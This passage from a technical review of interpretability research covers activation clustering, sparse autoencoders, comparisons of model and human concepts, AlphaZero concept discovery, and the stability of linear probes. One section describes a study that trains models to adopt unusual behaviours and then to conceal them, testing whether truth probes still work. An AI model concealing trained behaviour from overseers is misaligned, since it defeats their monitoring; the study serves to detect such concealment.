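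A few checks can help tell these cases apart. If a cluster is a mixture, a probe trained only on its members should separate the parts, for example "Swedish" from "Sweden". If it is an artefact, its boundary should move when the starting points or the value of $K$ change, and there should be about as many tokens near the boundary as elsewhere. If it reflects a new concept, it should remain after these changes, and someone who has read a description of the concept should be able to predict which new tokens belong. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators could find no meaning in 12.9% of the clusters they examined. The researchers point out that BERT may have learned relations between words that people can't recognize, so these clusters aren't necessarily artefacts.

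### Sparse autoencoders

Many of these mixtures exist because clustering puts each token in only one group, even when it fits several. "Swedish", for example, is both an adjective and a word about Sweden. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) argues that allowing only one group per token is a poor fit for language models. Under its assumptions about how text arises, training a model to predict the next token produces activations that are approximately weighted sums of contributions from many concepts, such as tense, topic and sentiment.

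The main alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which can give one token several features from its dictionary at once. In the basic version, an encoder computes the features' strengths $f = \max(0, W_e h + b_e)$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimizes $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. For "Swedish", an SAE could use one feature for adjectives and another for Sweden, and the second could also be active for "Sweden". The non-negative matrix factorization of AlphaZero's activations was an earlier method of this general kind.

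Combining features allows far more descriptions of a token. A codebook with 400 vectors can describe a token in 400 ways, while an SAE with 400 features, five of them active at a time, has about 83 billion combinations, before counting differences in the features' strengths.

SAE features make an explanation harder to read. Garg and colleagues point out that one concept may be split across several features, so someone has to decide which features to consider together and how strong a feature must be to count. Like clusters, SAE features come without names. Researchers can match them to human categories in the same way, by treating the tokens that activate a feature as its members, except that these groups can overlap. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, which affects how fine-grained the features are, much as $K$ does for clusters.

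Yu and colleagues compared their codebook with existing SAEs for two newer models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B. In their main comparison, they assigned each token to its most active SAE feature and removed the average activation of the tokens in that group. The codebook's concepts had larger effects. On news topics in Qwen, for example, confidence changed by 0.444 for the codebook and 0.338 for the SAE. But this procedure uses the SAE as a clustering method and ignores all but each token's strongest feature.

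They also switched off the SAE's five most active features directly, which is closer to how people normally use an SAE. The SAE then had a larger effect than the codebook in two of the six combinations of model and task. On toxic comments in Qwen, for example, it changed confidence by 0.327, compared with 0.304 for the codebook. The codebook also had the advantage of being trained on texts from the task, while the existing SAEs weren't built for these tasks.

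## Concepts that people and models do not share

A list of labels leaves out many concepts that people have and can't include any that they lack. Some researchers therefore compare models with people's judgements, such as which things are similar or which bird is the most typical. In chess, researchers have tried to teach experts concepts that seemed to be present only in the model.

### Which words belong together

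Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) compared people's similarity ratings with the neurons of Pythia models in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, using a method now known as ExpertLens. For each word, they took 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other words, all written by another language model. They tested every neuron as a detector for the word and counted it as an expert if its average precision was above 0.5. A perfect ranking of the sentences has an average precision of 1, and a random one has about 0.29, because 400 of the 1,400 sentences are about the word.

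The similarity of two words is the number of expert neurons they share, divided by the number that are experts for at least one of them. If "cat" had 300 experts, "dog" had 250 and they shared 150, their similarity would be 150/400, or 0.375. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare these values with human ratings of 1,000 word pairs.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with human ratings |
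|---|---|
| Expert neurons, 70 million parameters | 0.70 |
| Expert neurons, 1 billion | 0.77 |
| Expert neurons, 12 billion | 0.79 |
| Word embeddings, best result | 0.25 |
| Agreement between people | 0.84 |

The expert neurons match people's judgments almost as closely as people match each other's, but the comparison with embeddings is unfair. Each embedding was the final-layer activation for a single word, while the expert neurons drew on 400 sentences. Averaging the activations over the same sentences would have been a stronger baseline. The sentences may also inflate the result, since a text about cats is likely to mention dogs. The correlation was not significant at the first training checkpoint, so this overlap doesn't produce it in an untrained network, but it might in a network that has learned little more than which words occur together.

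The expert neurons also reflect categories. Of the neurons that were experts for all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts for "animal". The share was 8% among neurons that were experts for four related words from a random category, such as clothes.

Fedzechkina and colleagues found almost no difference between the two larger models, though they acknowledge that the task may be too easy to separate them. Studies of models' answers, rather than their activations, disagree about whether larger models are more like people. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models' ratings of word meanings are closer to people's, with size explaining about 16% of the variation. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of association that people and 21 models make with abstract concepts, and found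 no reliable benefit from size. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97.

People and models seem to agree more about concrete objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues of 4.7 million judgements about which of several objects is the odd one out. The dimensions that explained the models' choices aligned strongly with those that explained people's.

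People also differ from one another, so there isn't always a single human concept to match. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) compared a language model's associations with those of many people for 25 sensitive concepts. For 22 of them, the model was on average closer to any given person than people were to each other. A model can have this advantage just by always giving a typical answer, so the result doesn't make it more human than people are. If three people answer 2, 4 and 9 on some scale, they differ from each other by 4.7 on average, but from their mean of 5 by only 2.7. People's answers were in fact about 3.4 times as variable as the model's.

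### Categories and their typical members

Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models share people's categories and their sense of typicality. They digitized data from three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared the data with more than 40 models.

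K-means grouped the items' activations into as many clusters as there were human categories. The match was scored by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.45 for their input embeddings and about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word vectors from the early 2010s were also competitive, so recovering these categories doesn't take a sophisticated model.

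The match with typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models built to generate text. The layers that separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings less well than the input embeddings did.

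These low correlations are only weak evidence that models do not represent typicality. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of "robin" and "bird" depends on everything the embeddings encode, including how common the words are. Typicality could lie along a direction that contributes little to this similarity, just as a probe can decode grammatical number perfectly even when the embeddings do not cluster by it. Training a probe on typicality ratings for some categories and testing it on others would be more direct.

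Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people, who keep "inefficient" but richer concepts. They score a grouping $C$ of items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\|e_i - \bar{e}_c\|^2,$$

where $e_i$ is an item's embedding and $\bar{e}_c$ is the average embedding in its cluster. The first term is the number of bits that the cluster reveals about which item it is, and the second is the average squared distance to the cluster's centre. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

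This result follows almost automatically from the method, because all the distances come from the model's embeddings and K-means tries to minimize them. The six tokens used earlier to explain clustering give the same result. Percentages, amounts of money and words about Sweden score 1.58 + 1.17 = 2.75, while grouping the same tokens by part of speech, a human scheme, scores 1.25 + 3.79 = 5.04. To test whether people's concepts are inefficient, the researchers would need distances that reflect how people represent the items.

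### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

The comparisons so far start from human judgements, so they can't find a concept that only the model has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in the chess program whose activations McGrath and colleagues had probed for human ones. Their search for candidates used no human labels:

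1. They went through AlphaZero's own games and kept positions where two versions of the program, differing by 75 Elo points in strength, preferred different moves.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and several lines that it rejected.
3. They looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher than the rejected ones at every step.

If $z_t^+$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_{t,j}^-$ is the activation after $t$ moves of a line that departs from it at move $j$, the concept vector $v$ solves

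$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_{t,j}^- \ \text{ for all } t \text{ and } j.$$

Most of the weights end up at zero, as with an L1 penalty. As printed, the problem has the useless solution $v = 0$, so in practice the chosen line presumably had to score higher than the alternative by some margin. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

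Many of these vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to another network. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, that met the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more on these tests than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

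The other filter was for novelty. The researchers passed 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from the grandmaster games, no matter how many directions the researchers used. This removed another 27.1% of the vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 would pass both filters.

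A concept can pass the novelty filter and still be present in human games. In layer 19, where many of the concepts came from, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The concept vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so the directions from those games might reconstruct them better even if every grandmaster knew the idea. Applying the filter to familiar concepts, with vectors found in the same positions, would show how often it accepts concepts that aren't new.

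### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, without any explanation or name for the concept, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

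| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where it provoked a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, so in one line White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The grandmaster missed this idea but called it "clever" afterwards. He went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four.

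Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error is too small, because whole-number changes consistent with these results would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum, so it is probably not due only to chance in how the puzzles were divided.

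More seriously, the experiment had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned something general, for example that the answers tend to be quiet and counterintuitive, rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. For the student network, they used training on random positions as a control. The equivalent for people would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions for other concepts and give everyone the same final test.

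With so few players, the study can show that some of the world's best players agree with AlphaZero more often after seeing its solutions, but not how much of the gain comes from the concepts, whether it lasts, or whether it makes anyone better at chess. The researchers call it a proof of concept. They have a vector and example puzzles for each concept, but they acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

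### Early and late layers of a chess model

Human concepts might fade in a chess network's later layers if strong play depends on unfamiliar ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts from a standard test suite, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a pawn protects the knight). The best method, a version of the concept vectors described above, was often 80–85% accurate in the early layers, but its accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65% by layer 15.

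Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. However, linear probes can also fail to detect a concept when a network re-encodes it nonlinearly or moves it to another token. The researchers also tried a small neural network as a probe that read all the tokens, but its results can't show which explanation is right. With suitable weights, it could have computed the same score as their logistic regression, yet it was 12 to 17 percentage points less accurate on standard chess, so something must have gone wrong in training it.

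The probes' accuracy in early layers may also be misleading. The model's input included the move under consideration, and the test suite groups positions by the idea behind the best move. For a concept such as "advancement of the a, b and c pawns", the move is a strong clue to the concept. Probes on early layers might score well because those layers are still close to this input, and there was no probe on the raw input to test this.

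Results from AlphaZero suggest that these concepts do not fade in every network. In an earlier version of their study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found concept vectors for the same test suite. On new positions, the vectors satisfied the inequalities 92% of the time at layer 19 and 90% at layer 23, both near the network's output. AlphaZero plays at least as well, so a network can play strongly without losing these concepts.

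Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces and so makes memorized openings useless. They describe a 10–20% drop in accuracy, but their results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. They attribute the drop to memorized patterns in the model, but it could equally come from the probes, which were trained only on standard positions.

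### When a missing concept upsets the others

A concept missing from the human list can also distort the relationships between the listed concepts. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. Moving closer to one pole should mean moving away from the other, but if the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink.

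On a globe of radius 1, a point on the equator is 1.57 from each pole, measured along the surface. Travelling 0.5 north changes the distances to 1.07 and 2.07. Travelling halfway to the globe's centre changes both to 0.79, measured along the smaller sphere at that depth to its own poles. A traveller without the concept of depth can't explain why the distances to opposite poles both decreased.

The test for this uses the signs of three similarities. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between the two known concept directions, and let $S_{13}$ and $S_{23}$ be their similarities to a third direction found without labels, here a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The three are frustrated, a term from the physics of magnets, if

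$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{13}S_{23}).$$

The two distances oppose each other, so $Z_{12}$ is negative.

| Third concept | With distance to North Pole | With distance to South Pole | Product | Frustrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far north | − | + | − | no |
| Depth | − | − | + | yes |

Frustration is logically possible, although Parisini and colleagues call it a contradiction. For example, three directions in a plane at 120° to each other all have negative similarities. Frustration means only that the three can't all be arranged as agreeing or opposite positions on one scale, which suggests that another dimension matters.

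### Weighting by the task

An ordinary cosine is a poor measure for this test because it counts every coordinate of a direction equally, including those that don't matter for the task. Suppose two directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. If the second coordinate counts for only a hundredth as much as the first in the task, the similarity becomes (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83, which could change the result of the test.

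To find the weights, Parisini and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the outcome of the task from the activations. At an activation $a$, let $p$ be the network's predicted probability and $g$ the gradient of its score, which is the direction that changes the prediction fastest. They average over activations where the network is unsure,

$$\bar{F} = \text{average of } p(1-p)\,g g^\top,$$

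and replace the ordinary product $q \cdot d$ of two directions with $q^\top \bar{F} d$, dividing by their lengths in the same geometry.

Frustration can appear only when the average covers activations at which the task depends on different directions. At a single activation, only the direction $g$ counts, so every similarity is +1 or −1, depending on whether the two directions push the prediction the same way. Three such signs are always consistent with each other. The same is true if the gradient points the same way everywhere, as in logistic regression.

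The researchers simulated 8,000 locations on a round Earth and 8,000 on a flat one, and turned each location's depth and its distances to the two poles into noisy 64-dimensional activations. On the flat Earth, depth does not affect the distances to the poles. The task was to predict whether a treasure lay within a given distance of a fixed point. Over 50 repetitions, the task-weighted frustration score was higher for the round Earth (p = 0.0054), while the unweighted score did not clearly differ between the two (p = 0.118).

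The first p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers tried five definitions of "unsure" and chose the one with the strongest effect, a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The difference had the same sign with all five. A p-value of 0.118 doesn't show that the unweighted score contains no signal. Better evidence comes from a further simulation with 600 datasets, in which the weighted score detected frustration with p below 0.0001, while the unweighted score still did not reliably detect it.

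Another test of the method used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, and the hidden concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which goes up with both. One model learned to predict sarcasm from the two known concepts, and another learned to predict it from all three. Adding intensity lowered the weighted frustration between positive and negative sentiment (p = 0.0488), but not the unweighted frustration. A test on photographs of gulls and terns gave a similar result.

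This is modest evidence. The p-value comes from ten rounds of cross-validation whose training sets overlap heavily, so the rounds are not independent. The researchers also did not test whether adding an unrelated third concept would lower the score too. Most importantly, they already knew which concept was missing. They showed that the score falls when that concept is added, but not that the score can help anyone find a concept they hadn't thought of.

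### A missing concept or an artefact

When a model's directions or groups don't match human concepts, the set of human concepts may be incomplete, or the mismatch may come from how researchers extracted the directions or groups. Frustration scores could reflect either problem, because the third direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, whose features can be odd. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined features whose automatic descriptions mention coffee and found that those active on "cappuccino" respond only to the fragment "app". The frustration score for a pair of concepts uses only the most frustrating of 60 or 300 features, so one odd feature could determine it.

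Two tests can help distinguish a concept that people lack from an artefact. Examples of the concept should help a learner with new cases more than other examples of the same quality do. Adding the concept to the human set should also reduce frustration more than adding an unrelated concept does. AlphaZero's concepts have passed the first test with a network as the learner, which is good evidence that the concept vectors capture real regularities in how AlphaZero plays. The evidence that people lack these concepts is much weaker. The low typicality correlations and the fading chess concepts are more likely due to the choice of measure than to models representing things in a way that is alien to people.

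A set of human concepts can also be incomplete in two ways: the list may omit a concept people already have, or people may lack the concept themselves. The list in the sarcasm experiment omitted the intensity of feelings, which everyone understands, so a longer list would be enough. The flat-Earth navigator lacked the concept itself. AlphaZero may be somewhere in between. Schut and colleagues suggest that it often combines familiar ideas but prioritizes them differently, for example by giving less weight to material and switching play more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, a grandmaster could miss a move even if a probe found every concept in the plan behind it among the known human concepts.

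## Stability across new samples, further training and other models

Most of the matches described so far come from one set of examples and one version of one model. A researcher who collects new examples may get a different direction for the same concept. Further training may change the activations enough that an old probe stops working, and another model's activations may have a different number of coordinates.

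### New samples

The difference-of-means probe makes it easy to work out how much a direction depends on the sample. Suppose that one coordinate of the activation has variance $\sigma^2$ among the negative examples. Its average over $N$ independent examples has variance

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\,(\underbrace{\sigma^2 + \dots + \sigma^2}_{N\ \text{terms}}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N},$$

because the variances of independent terms add up, and dividing a sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$. The same holds for the $n$ positive examples. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, so the total over all coordinates is

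$$V = \frac{T_+}{n} + \frac{T_-}{N},$$

where $T_+$ and $T_-$ are the variances of the positive and negative examples, summed over the coordinates. With ten times as many examples of both kinds, $V$ falls to a tenth. If only the negatives increase, the gain is smaller. Starting from 50 of each, with $T_+ = T_-$, ten times as many negatives lower $V$ by only 45%.

A probe's direction can vary a lot between samples even if the probe works well. Suppose activations have 2,048 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the true averages of the two classes are 4 apart. With 100 examples per class, $V$, the expected squared sampling error in the difference between the averages, is about 41, while the true squared distance is only 16. Two researchers with separate samples would get directions with a cosine of about $16/(16+41) = 0.28$, or 74° apart. Yet each probe would have an AUROC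 of about 0.93 on new examples, because the errors are spread over many coordinates and mostly cancel out in the score. With 1,000 examples per class, the cosine would be about 0.80 and the AUROC 0.99. Comparing directions or using them for steering therefore requires more examples than detection alone.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied the common case in which a researcher contrasts a few labelled examples of a concept with random inputs. They kept the concept examples fixed and varied only the random ones, so the variance of the difference of means is just $T_-/N$. They proved that the variance of directions from logistic regression with an L2 penalty also falls as $1/N$, assuming that the direction converges as $N$ grows and that the random examples surround the concept's average.

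The experiments covered images, tables, text, and combined image and text inputs. Each run used $N$ random examples, with $N$ between 10 and 300, and 50 directions were computed for each value of $N$ tested. The variance of the directions fell roughly as $1/N$ in every setting. The layer and training details mostly changed how large the variance was to begin with, so a sample size large enough for one model may be too small for another.

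This variance doesn't include the error from the concept examples themselves. Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples per concept on average, so this error can be substantial, and adding random examples doesn't reduce it. A larger sample from one source also can't correct for that source's peculiarities. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which directions for the same concept had low cosine similarity when they were learned from different datasets.

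### Importance scores that stay noisy

An image's sensitivity to "stripes" is how much a network's "zebra" score changes when the image's activation moves a small step towards "stripes". Researchers calculate it as the dot product of the score's gradient with respect to the activation and the direction for "stripes". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity. A score near 1 suggests that stripes count in favour of "zebra", and a score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

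The variance of each sensitivity falls as $1/N$, like that of the direction. But Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off above zero. They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is close to zero. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, and a small error in the direction is enough to flip the sign for a borderline image. The same error affects many such images at once, so using more zebra images doesn't average it out.

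For example, suppose an image's sensitivity would settle at 0.01 with unlimited random examples, and its standard deviation with $N$ examples is $1/\sqrt{N}$. The sign is then wrong 46% of the time with 100 examples and still wrong 16% of the time with 10,000. The theoretical argument that the variance never reaches zero depends on images whose sensitivity settles at exactly zero. Such images should be rare, so the variance will probably start falling again, but this may take far more than the 300 random examples in the experiments.

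The best sample size therefore depends on what the direction is for. For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using as many random examples as possible in a single run. They also recommend the difference of means, which gave the most stable directions for a given amount of computation. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. With $s$ independent runs of a given size, the variance of the average falls as $1/s$.

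But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the runs share. If every zebra image had a sensitivity that settled at 0.01 with unlimited examples, the score would be 1. In runs with 100 random examples, each image would have a positive sensitivity only 54% of the time, so the average score would approach 0.54 as runs were added. That average would be very stable but would wrongly suggest that stripes hardly matter. A researcher can check for this error by doubling the number of examples per run and seeing whether the average changes.

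### Lost, moved or used differently

After a model is trained further, an old probe may stop working because the information is gone or lies along a different direction. The old probe may also keep working while the model's answers change, because later layers use the same information differently. A researcher can often tell these cases apart by testing the old probe on the new activations, fitting a new probe to them, and comparing the model's answers before and after the training.

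| Change | Old probe | New probe | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information lost | fails | fails | probably get worse |
| Direction moved | fails | works | may stay the same |
| Later layers use it differently | works | works | change |

The changes can occur together, and a new probe may also fail for the other reasons described earlier, such as too few examples or a nonlinear encoding.

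Further training can change activations in very simple ways. If it adds the same vector to every activation, all the probe's scores shift by the same amount, and resetting the threshold repairs the probe. If it rotates the activations, the probe needs new weights. Leask and Al Moubayed developed a way to write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 activations, which makes the probe insensitive to such transformations. They found that simple transformations sometimes partly explained why probes transferred badly from a base model to a fine-tuned one, and that the activations had changed less than other methods suggested.

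### Concepts during pretraining

Testing for these changes during a model's original training requires saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used 19 checkpoints, from training step 1 to step 143,000, of two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. At every layer and checkpoint, they fitted new linear probes for 12 concepts, including parts of speech, kinds of named entity and how common a token is. They measured how decodable each concept was by selectivity, which compares a probe's performance on the real labels with performance on random labels.

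They also measured how strongly training was acting on each concept. For every next-token prediction, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Let the columns of $U$ be $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the probe's concept directions. The share of the squared gradient that lies in this subspace is

$$\pi = \frac{\sum \|U^\top g\|^2}{\sum \|g\|^2}.$$

A random subspace would get $k/d$ of the gradient on average, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Wang and colleagues take $\log_2$ of the ratio between $\pi$ and $k/d$, then subtract the same quantity for a control probe trained on random labels. They call the result Concept Energy. For parts of speech in the smaller model, the median from step 64 onwards was 0.38, so the concept's subspace got about 30% more of the gradient than the control probe's subspace.

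Selectivity usually rose and then stayed high, but Concept Energy often went up and down. About 45% of its curves for individual layers had more than one peak. The first clear peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. This order depends on which point on the energy curve is used. The highest peak came before the steepest rise for 8 concepts in the smaller model and 7 in the larger one. The point by which half of the total energy had accumulated came before it for only 4 concepts in each model.

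The smaller model's predictions were closest to plain token frequencies at step 256, then moved away from them as the model learned to use more of the context. But token frequency remained easy to decode. This is a mild example of a model keeping information but using it differently.

These results show that concepts can stay decodable for most of pretraining, but not that their directions stay the same. Each checkpoint gets a new probe, so the selectivity curve would look the same even if the direction rotated between checkpoints. Concept Energy doesn't measure rotation either, and Wang and colleagues say it isn't evidence that the model uses the concept. Applying each checkpoint's probe to the next checkpoint would test whether the direction lasts.

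### Before and after post-training

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) ran this kind of test on six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, training linear probes on one version of a model and testing them on the other, in both directions. Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

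The measure of success was $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUROC})$, where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and 2 corresponds to 0.92. At the positions of the text itself, switching versions lowered the probes' $d'$ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth, roughly the difference between an AUROC of 0.90 and one of 0.88. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the drop grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the top third of the layers.

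The small loss at the text positions is limited evidence of stability, because most of the probes for textbooks and newspapers already had the highest score that the number of texts allows, so a moderate decline might not have shown up. Scores for the chat messages had more room to fall, and their largest loss in any model was 0.16. Laubrock also standardized each version's activations separately, which removes any shift or rescaling of individual coordinates. An old probe applied without this step could show a larger drop.

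At the last position, the direction had moved and some information had also become harder to decode. Old probes still worked partially in most cases, and new probes worked better, as expected if the direction had moved. After post-training, however, even new probes did worse on at least one set of texts in four of the six model families. In Gemma 3 4B, their $d'$ for textbooks fell by 0.90.

Post-training also changed the models' answers, lowering their $d'$ by 0.34 on average. The answers were much worse than the probes even before post-training. To find where the change happened, Laubrock copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions. In the 32-layer model Apertus, the answers about textbooks had an AUROC of 0.62 before fine-tuning and 0.49 after it. At layer 16, giving the fine-tuned model the base model's activations for the text made no real difference (0.47), but giving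 it the base model's activations for the question after the text restored the original performance (0.61).

This supports the view that post-training changed how the model uses its information about the text. But by layer 16, later positions have already taken in information from the text in lower layers. When Laubrock copied lower-layer activations from the fine-tuned Apertus model into the base model, the activations for the text accounted for 22–46% of the change. In OLMo 2, copying the activations for the text made no difference at any layer.

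Post-training improved some models' answers about negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A probe at the last position could separate true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but some of those models couldn't answer correctly. The AUROC of the answers was 0.71 for base OLMo 2 and 0.27 for base Apertus, and supervised fine-tuning raised both above 0.99. In OLMo 2, part of the improvement came from changes in the activations of the statement itself.

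Laubrock also trained probes on simple statements without "not" and tested them on the negated ones. In the base models, these probes usually ranked true statements below false ones, with an AUROC of 0.18 for OLMo 2 and 0.16 for Apertus. They seem to have tracked whether the city and the country belong together, but a correct pairing makes a negated statement false. After fine-tuning, probes trained in the same way reached 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 0.98 for Apertus. Fine-tuning can therefore change how well a probe works on new kinds of sentences, as well as on the kind it was trained on.

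Changing the type of text harmed the authorship probes more than post-training did. In the Gemma models, probes trained on newspaper segments ranked chat messages in the wrong order, with a median AUROC of about 0.37. Laubrock found the same kind of mistake in OLMo 2's answers after fine-tuning it on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts, mixed with ordinary conversations. The answers improved greatly on newspapers and textbooks but fell below chance on chats.

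### Old probes for belief

Further training is sometimes meant to change what a model believes, which makes an old probe's errors harder to interpret. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about an invented world to give each model one of four unusual behaviours. They compared the usual method, training the finished assistant directly, with grafting, which trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting change in weights to the assistant. They then trained the models to conceal the behaviour.

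Before any of this, they fitted linear probes for truth on unrelated factual statements. They then used the same probes on the changed models, to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. The AUROCs, averaged over the four behaviours, were:

| Model | Unmodified | Documents, grafted | Documents, direct | Concealment, grafted | Concealment, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
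| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

In Qwen, the old probes lost much of their accuracy after the first stage of training, on the documents, and regained some or nearly all of it after the second. The direction may have moved away and partly back, since the recovery suggests that the first stage did not simply erase the information.

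The probes may also have correctly detected a change in the model's beliefs. When asked, the unmodified Qwen model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. The figure was 53% after direct training on the documents, which had nothing to do with the company, and 18% after grafting. If a probe gives "the Tyrell Corporation exists" a higher score after either change, it may be reflecting what the model believes, even though the statement is false. The labels in this test describe the world, so the AUROC falls whether the probe has failed or the model's beliefs have changed.

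Llama's results look more like a change in how the model uses its information. Direct training reduced the gap between the average probabilities its answers gave to real and fictional things from 86.5 to 50.3 percentage points, while the old probes lost hardly any accuracy. But a gap between averages can shrink while the ranking stays the same, so it would be fairer to compare the AUROC of the answers with that of the probes.

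### Comparing clusterings

Clusterings need a different test because they have no weight vector to carry over to the new model. The clusters also have no fixed order, so cluster 7 in one model might correspond to cluster 212 in another, or to none. The concept-based alignment score, which Specht and colleagues adapted from work on images, avoids matching clusters by comparing which pairs of tokens each clustering puts together.

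Each token $i$ has a list $P_i$ of its degrees of membership in the clusters. The similarity of two tokens under this clustering is

$$s_P(i,j) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|P_i - P_j\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. It is 1 if both tokens belong fully to the same cluster and 0 if they belong fully to different ones. If $Q$ is the other clustering, the score is 1 minus the average of $|s_P(i,j) - s_Q(i,j)|$ over all pairs.

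Take the tokens "Sweden", "Swedish" and "Danish". Suppose that clustering $P$ groups them by country and clustering $Q$ groups them by part of speech.

| Pair | Similarity in $P$ | Similarity in $Q$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Swedish | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sweden, Danish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swedish, Danish | 0 | 1 | 1 |

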